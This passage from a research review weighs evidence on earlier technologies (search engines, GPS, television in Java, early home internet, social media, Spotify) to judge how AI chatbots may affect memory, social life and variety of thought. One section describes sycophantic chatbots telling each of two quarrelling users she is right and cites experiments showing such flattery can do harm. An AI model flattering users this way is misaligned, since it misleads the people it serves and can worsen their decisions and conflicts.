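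Sparrow objected that the replication had shown participants the same words repeatedly, made the accompanying memory task too easy and used outdated internet terms. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, addressed these objections in a new experiment in Germany and analysed the results of 89 people. The table shows their average time to identify a word's colour, in milliseconds.

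| | After easy questions | After hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| General words | 830 | 825 |
| Internet words | 901 | 821 |
| Extra delay for internet words | 71 | −4 |

If hard questions made people think of the internet, the extra delay should have been longer after hard questions. It was shorter, though this could be due to chance. Hesselmann calculated that the data were five times as likely if the effect did not exist as if it did.

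The finding about looking facts up later has held up better. Other experiments have found that people remember information less well when they think a computer has saved it, but only if they have seen it save things reliably. Saving one file can also help people learn the contents of the next. These results look more like sensible planning than failing memory. The British Psychological Society pointed out that the 2011 experiments did not involve the internet, and that writing the facts in a notebook might have had the same effect.

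Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles and reported a moderate overall effect of searching the internet. But they pooled memory tests with brain recordings and measures of people's confidence in their own intelligence, and the effect sizes ranged from −0.85 to 4.38. An average of such different measures can't show whether, or how much, searching has harmed people's memories.

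### Navigation devices and spatial memory

Navigation devices are a closer comparison with AI because they can take over a whole task. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 young adults who regularly drove in Montreal. Participants explored two virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks and had to remember which paths led to hidden objects. Those who had used GPS for more hours over their lives noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps.

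These correlations were around −0.2, on a scale where 0 means no link and −1 means a perfect negative link. If the scores followed bell curves, about 56% of people with above-average GPS use would have a below-average memory score, compared with 50% if there were no link.

Three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on some measures. In one maze, the correlation with GPS use was −0.68 for the second round of the final test but 0.05 for the first. With only 13 people, one or two unusual drivers could produce this pattern.

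Poor spatial memory may lead people to use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot think this is unlikely, because heavy users rated their sense of direction no lower than light users did. But those ratings were a poor guide to performance. In one maze they had no significant relationship with any result, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse on the final test. People with weak spatial memory might therefore have come to rely on GPS without thinking of themselves as bad navigators.

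The meta-analysis *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) found that GPS use was associated with slightly poorer knowledge of the surroundings (a correlation of −0.18) and a poorer sense of direction (−0.25), but not with poorer wayfinding. The researchers rated 69% of the studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias.

The results also depended on the type of study. All five studies that asked people how much they used GPS linked heavier use to poorer knowledge of the surroundings. Of the six experiments that had some participants navigate with GPS, two found that these participants learned the surroundings less well, two found that they learned them better and two found no difference. Self-selection may therefore explain part of the link, although the experiments tested what people learned on particular routes, not the effect of years of use. *Video gaming,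 but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation performance* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024) found no significant link between GPS reliance and wayfinding among 822 Americans who played a navigation game.

### Television in Indonesian villages

Television provides the best evidence that an earlier technology reduced social life. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam suggested that television was a major reason Americans were participating less in organised groups. *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (Olken, 2009) tested the idea in more than 600 villages on Java, Indonesia, where mountains block television signals to some villages but not others. Villages with good and poor reception were otherwise much alike, so Olken could treat reception almost as if it had been assigned at random.

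With each extra channel a village could receive, people spent about seven more minutes a day watching television and seven more listening to the radio. The village also had about 7% fewer social groups, or about a dozen of the 179 in an average village. Adults took part in about 4% fewer kinds of social activity and reported less trust in others. They did not make up for this by meeting informally.

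Olken got a similar result with a second method, which used the arrival of private television. Before 1993, most of Indonesia had only one channel, run by the government. As private channels spread, each additional one lowered by 2.4 percentage points the chance that a person had taken part in any social organisation in the past three months.

Olken also tested Putnam's claim that less participation leads to worse government. All the villages were building roads under a programme that required public meetings. Where television reception was better, fewer people attended the meetings, but just as many spoke, and Olken found no sign that officials stole more of the money. He cautions that television could have affected local government in other ways.

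This study could detect a loss to people who don't use the technology themselves, which most research on AI would miss. If a savings group closes because too few people come, even a villager who never watches television has one fewer group to join.

### The "Internet paradox"

*Internet paradox* (1998), an early study of home internet use by Robert Kraut and colleagues, caused similar alarm. It followed 169 people in 73 Pittsburgh households during their first one to two years online. Heavier users talked less with their families, had shrinking social circles, and became lonelier and more depressed. The researchers called this a paradox because participants used the internet mainly to communicate, which usually does people good.

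Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues' *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (2001) followed up the original families. Among 208 family members, heavier internet use was still linked to growing stress, but the other harms had faded. Depressive symptoms had increased with internet use in the first period and decreased with it in the second. One possible reason is that few of the participants' friends and relatives were online in 1995, so an evening on the internet could hardly have been spent with them. But the participants had also gained experience and the internet had changed, and the study could not separate these explanations.

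The researchers then recruited 446 people in households that had recently bought a computer or a television, and followed them for a year from 1998. As an experiment, they gave half of the computer buyers free internet access and the rest $225. Within six months, 84% of the households given $225 had gone online anyway, compared with 94% of those given free access, so the researchers abandoned the experiment and compared heavier and lighter users instead. This time, heavier use was associated with growing social circles and slightly more time spent in person with friends and family.

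The average did not apply to everyone. Outgoing people became less lonely if they used the internet more, while introverts became lonelier. *Internet Paradox Revisited*, the journal article on the same research, calls this a "rich get richer" pattern. A few years later, then, the original alarm was wrong about most people, but it may have been right about some.

### Leaving social media

Experiments on social media have been much larger. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* studied mood in the six weeks before the 2020 American election. According to Northeastern University, the study recruited nearly 20,000 Facebook users and 15,500 Instagram users. Some deactivated their accounts for all six weeks and others for only the first week.

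People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for one week. For Instagram, the gain from leaving for longer was 0.041 standard deviations. An effect of 0.060 means that a random person from the six-week group would feel better than a random person from the one-week group about 52% of the time. The Facebook effect seemed to come mainly from people over 35, and the Instagram effect from women under 25. Leaving may also help more than usual during an election campaign.

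PsyPost describes a review of similar experiments, which found that giving up social media had no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. This need not contradict the election trials. An experiment with two equal groups would need about 8,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues' study of giving up AI had 625 people, so it could easily have missed an effect of this size on mood.

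Surveys of teenagers are consistent with social media having larger effects on some groups. *Adolescent life satisfaction and social media use* (Twenge, Diomino and Rio, 2026) analysed answers from more than 270,000 teenagers in 47 countries. Among girls, those who used social media for less than an hour a day were the most satisfied with their lives, and satisfaction declined with longer use. But unhappiness may also lead girls to spend more time online. The World Happiness Report (2026) notes that Latin American countries combine heavy use with high youth wellbeing. For girls in the UK and Ireland, a strong sense of belonging at school made about four times as much difference to life satisfaction as using social media lightly rather than heavily.

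Trials of individuals leaving a platform can also fail to show what would happen if everyone left. Sunstein (2026) reports in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* that people would pay far less to use social media than they would demand to give it up, and that many use it because others do. A student who leaves the app where her classmates make plans misses out on them. If the whole class left, they would have to make plans another way, and she might be better off.

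Although researchers have not settled the dispute, Australia raised the minimum age for ten social media platforms from 13 to 16 in December 2025, and the World Happiness Report lists Denmark, France and Spain among the countries planning similar rules.

### Music and podcasts

Streaming services record what people choose, so researchers can measure variety directly. In *Changing Their Tune* (2018), Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg found that people who took up music streaming listened to more music and a wider variety of it than similar people who had not. Cheap access to a huge catalogue had widened individual listeners' range. The difference shrank over time but was still there after six months.

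Recommendations, by contrast, seem to reduce variety. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (2020), Ashton Anderson and colleagues found that people's listening was less varied when it came from recommendations than when they chose for themselves. People whose listening became more varied over time also came to rely less on recommendations. These findings are correlations, but an experiment on podcasts had a similar result.

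In that experiment, *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020), Spotify recommended podcasts to some users based on the music they played, and recommended podcasts popular with people like them to others. Personalised recommendations increased podcast listening by 29%. They reduced the variety of each person's podcasts by about 12% but increased the variety across all users by 6%, so listeners differed more from one another. Some rise across users was to be expected, because the comparison group saw only popular shows. Still, the personalised recommendations did not send everyone to the same few hits, as some had feared.

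### Producing content as well as distributing it

Critics suggest that AI differs from these technologies in several ways. Comparing AI directly with an older technology would provide the best evidence for each difference, but few studies have done this.

A search engine can find a wedding speech that someone else wrote, but a chatbot can write one about the user's own friends. Two experiments suggest that this difference matters. Sterling Williams-Ceci's team found that live suggestions from an AI shifted opinions more than a list of the same arguments did. In Kosmyna's small study, ChatGPT users were less able to quote their own essays than people who used a search engine.

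Navigation devices already do some of their users' work by planning the route instead of just supplying a map. AI is new in that it can also write arguments, apologies and other text that expresses a person's views. There is reasonable evidence that this changes what people learn and think in the short term, but no one has shown that its effect over several years is larger than that of search engines.

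### Many tasks in one tool

A driver who relies on GPS loses practice at finding the way. A chatbot can help with that as well as with writing emails and settling arguments, so relying on it could reduce practice at more skills.

Suppose relying on a tool lowers each skill it replaces by an effect size of 0.1. The loss would hardly matter if the tool did only one task, but a tool for twenty tasks could leave someone slightly worse at all of them. Together, these losses might noticeably reduce the person's competence, though a study of any one skill would probably miss the effect. Because AI does many more kinds of task than GPS, this is a good reason to worry about it more, but so far the argument is only plausible. Smartphones had already combined maps, calculators and diaries, and people may practise other skills in the time they save. Researchers would have to measure many skills in the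 same people over several years to find out.

### Adapting to the user

Streaming services and social media feeds already adapt to their users. Matz and colleagues' personalised agents often narrowed a person's range, much as Spotify's recommendations did. For choices like these, AI seems to continue an existing trend.

A chatbot can also adapt what it says is true or right to each user, which a recommendation system does only indirectly. A sycophantic chatbot can tell each of two quarrelling sisters that she is right, whereas a newspaper prints the same editorial for every reader. Experiments on flattering advice show that this can do harm, but they don't show that it does more harm than a flattering friend or an online forum full of people with the same grievance.

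### Replying as a partner

People have long felt attached to characters on radio and television, but those characters could not answer them. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot relieved loneliness while YouTube had little effect. This is good evidence that the ability to answer matters for the first fifteen minutes, but Guingrich and Graziano's three-week trial found that a chatbot had no such advantage over word games.

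If the internet's early harms faded because users' friends and relatives came online, any harms from chatbots may not fade in the same way, because ChatGPT users are still talking to a chatbot however many other people join. Someone may still use a chatbot to find a local choir or plan a dinner, but the benefit then comes from the singing or the dinner, and depends on the person going.

### A few similar models for millions of people

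Television broadcast the same material to millions of people at the same time. Before 1993, most Indonesians with a television could get only one channel, a narrower source than any chatbot. The similarity between different companies' models therefore does not by itself make AI a greater force for homogenization than broadcasting.

AI differs from earlier media in that it can put shared material into people's own work. Two neighbours who watched the same television programme in 1990 still wrote their own letters, but if both now ask a chatbot for help, it can affect what the letters say. Experiments support this difference, finding that AI help tends to make creative work somewhat more alike. But Doshi and Hauser compared AI users with people who received no outside ideas, so their result doesn't show whether a chatbot makes stories more alike than a popular television series or the first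 page of search results would.

Chatbot users also can't easily see what other users have received. Television viewers know where a catchphrase comes from, but someone who gets a metaphor from a chatbot may believe it is original and keep it. This could make convergence harder to notice and correct. The concern is only plausible for now, and the decline of "delve" in podcasts shows that people can sometimes recognise a shared phrase and stop using it.

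### What earlier technologies can predict

The record on earlier technologies gives reason to expect that AI will have modest average effects on mood and social life, and larger effects on particular groups. Careful studies of social media have not found that it made people in general much unhappier, so a claim that AI has done so needs strong evidence. The record also gives reason to distrust the first striking result about AI, whether alarming or reassuring, until someone has repeated it with more people.

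We can't predict from earlier technologies whether AI's effects will fade. The harms in the Pittsburgh study faded within about three years, while Olken could still detect television's effect on village life a decade after private channels arrived. Even a good explanation of that difference might not apply to chatbots, which change every few months. No earlier machine could offer reasons for and against almost any personal decision, so GPS and search engines are weak evidence of how relying on AI will affect people's judgment.

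Most of the evidence that earlier effects were small comes from comparing individuals within the same society, which misses whatever a technology does to everyone at once. Olken avoided this problem by comparing whole villages whose access to television differed because of mountains. To study AI this way, researchers would need whole communities that received it later than others for reasons unrelated to their wealth or interests. They may have little time to find such communities, since the Pittsburgh researchers lost their comparison group in six months as its members went online.
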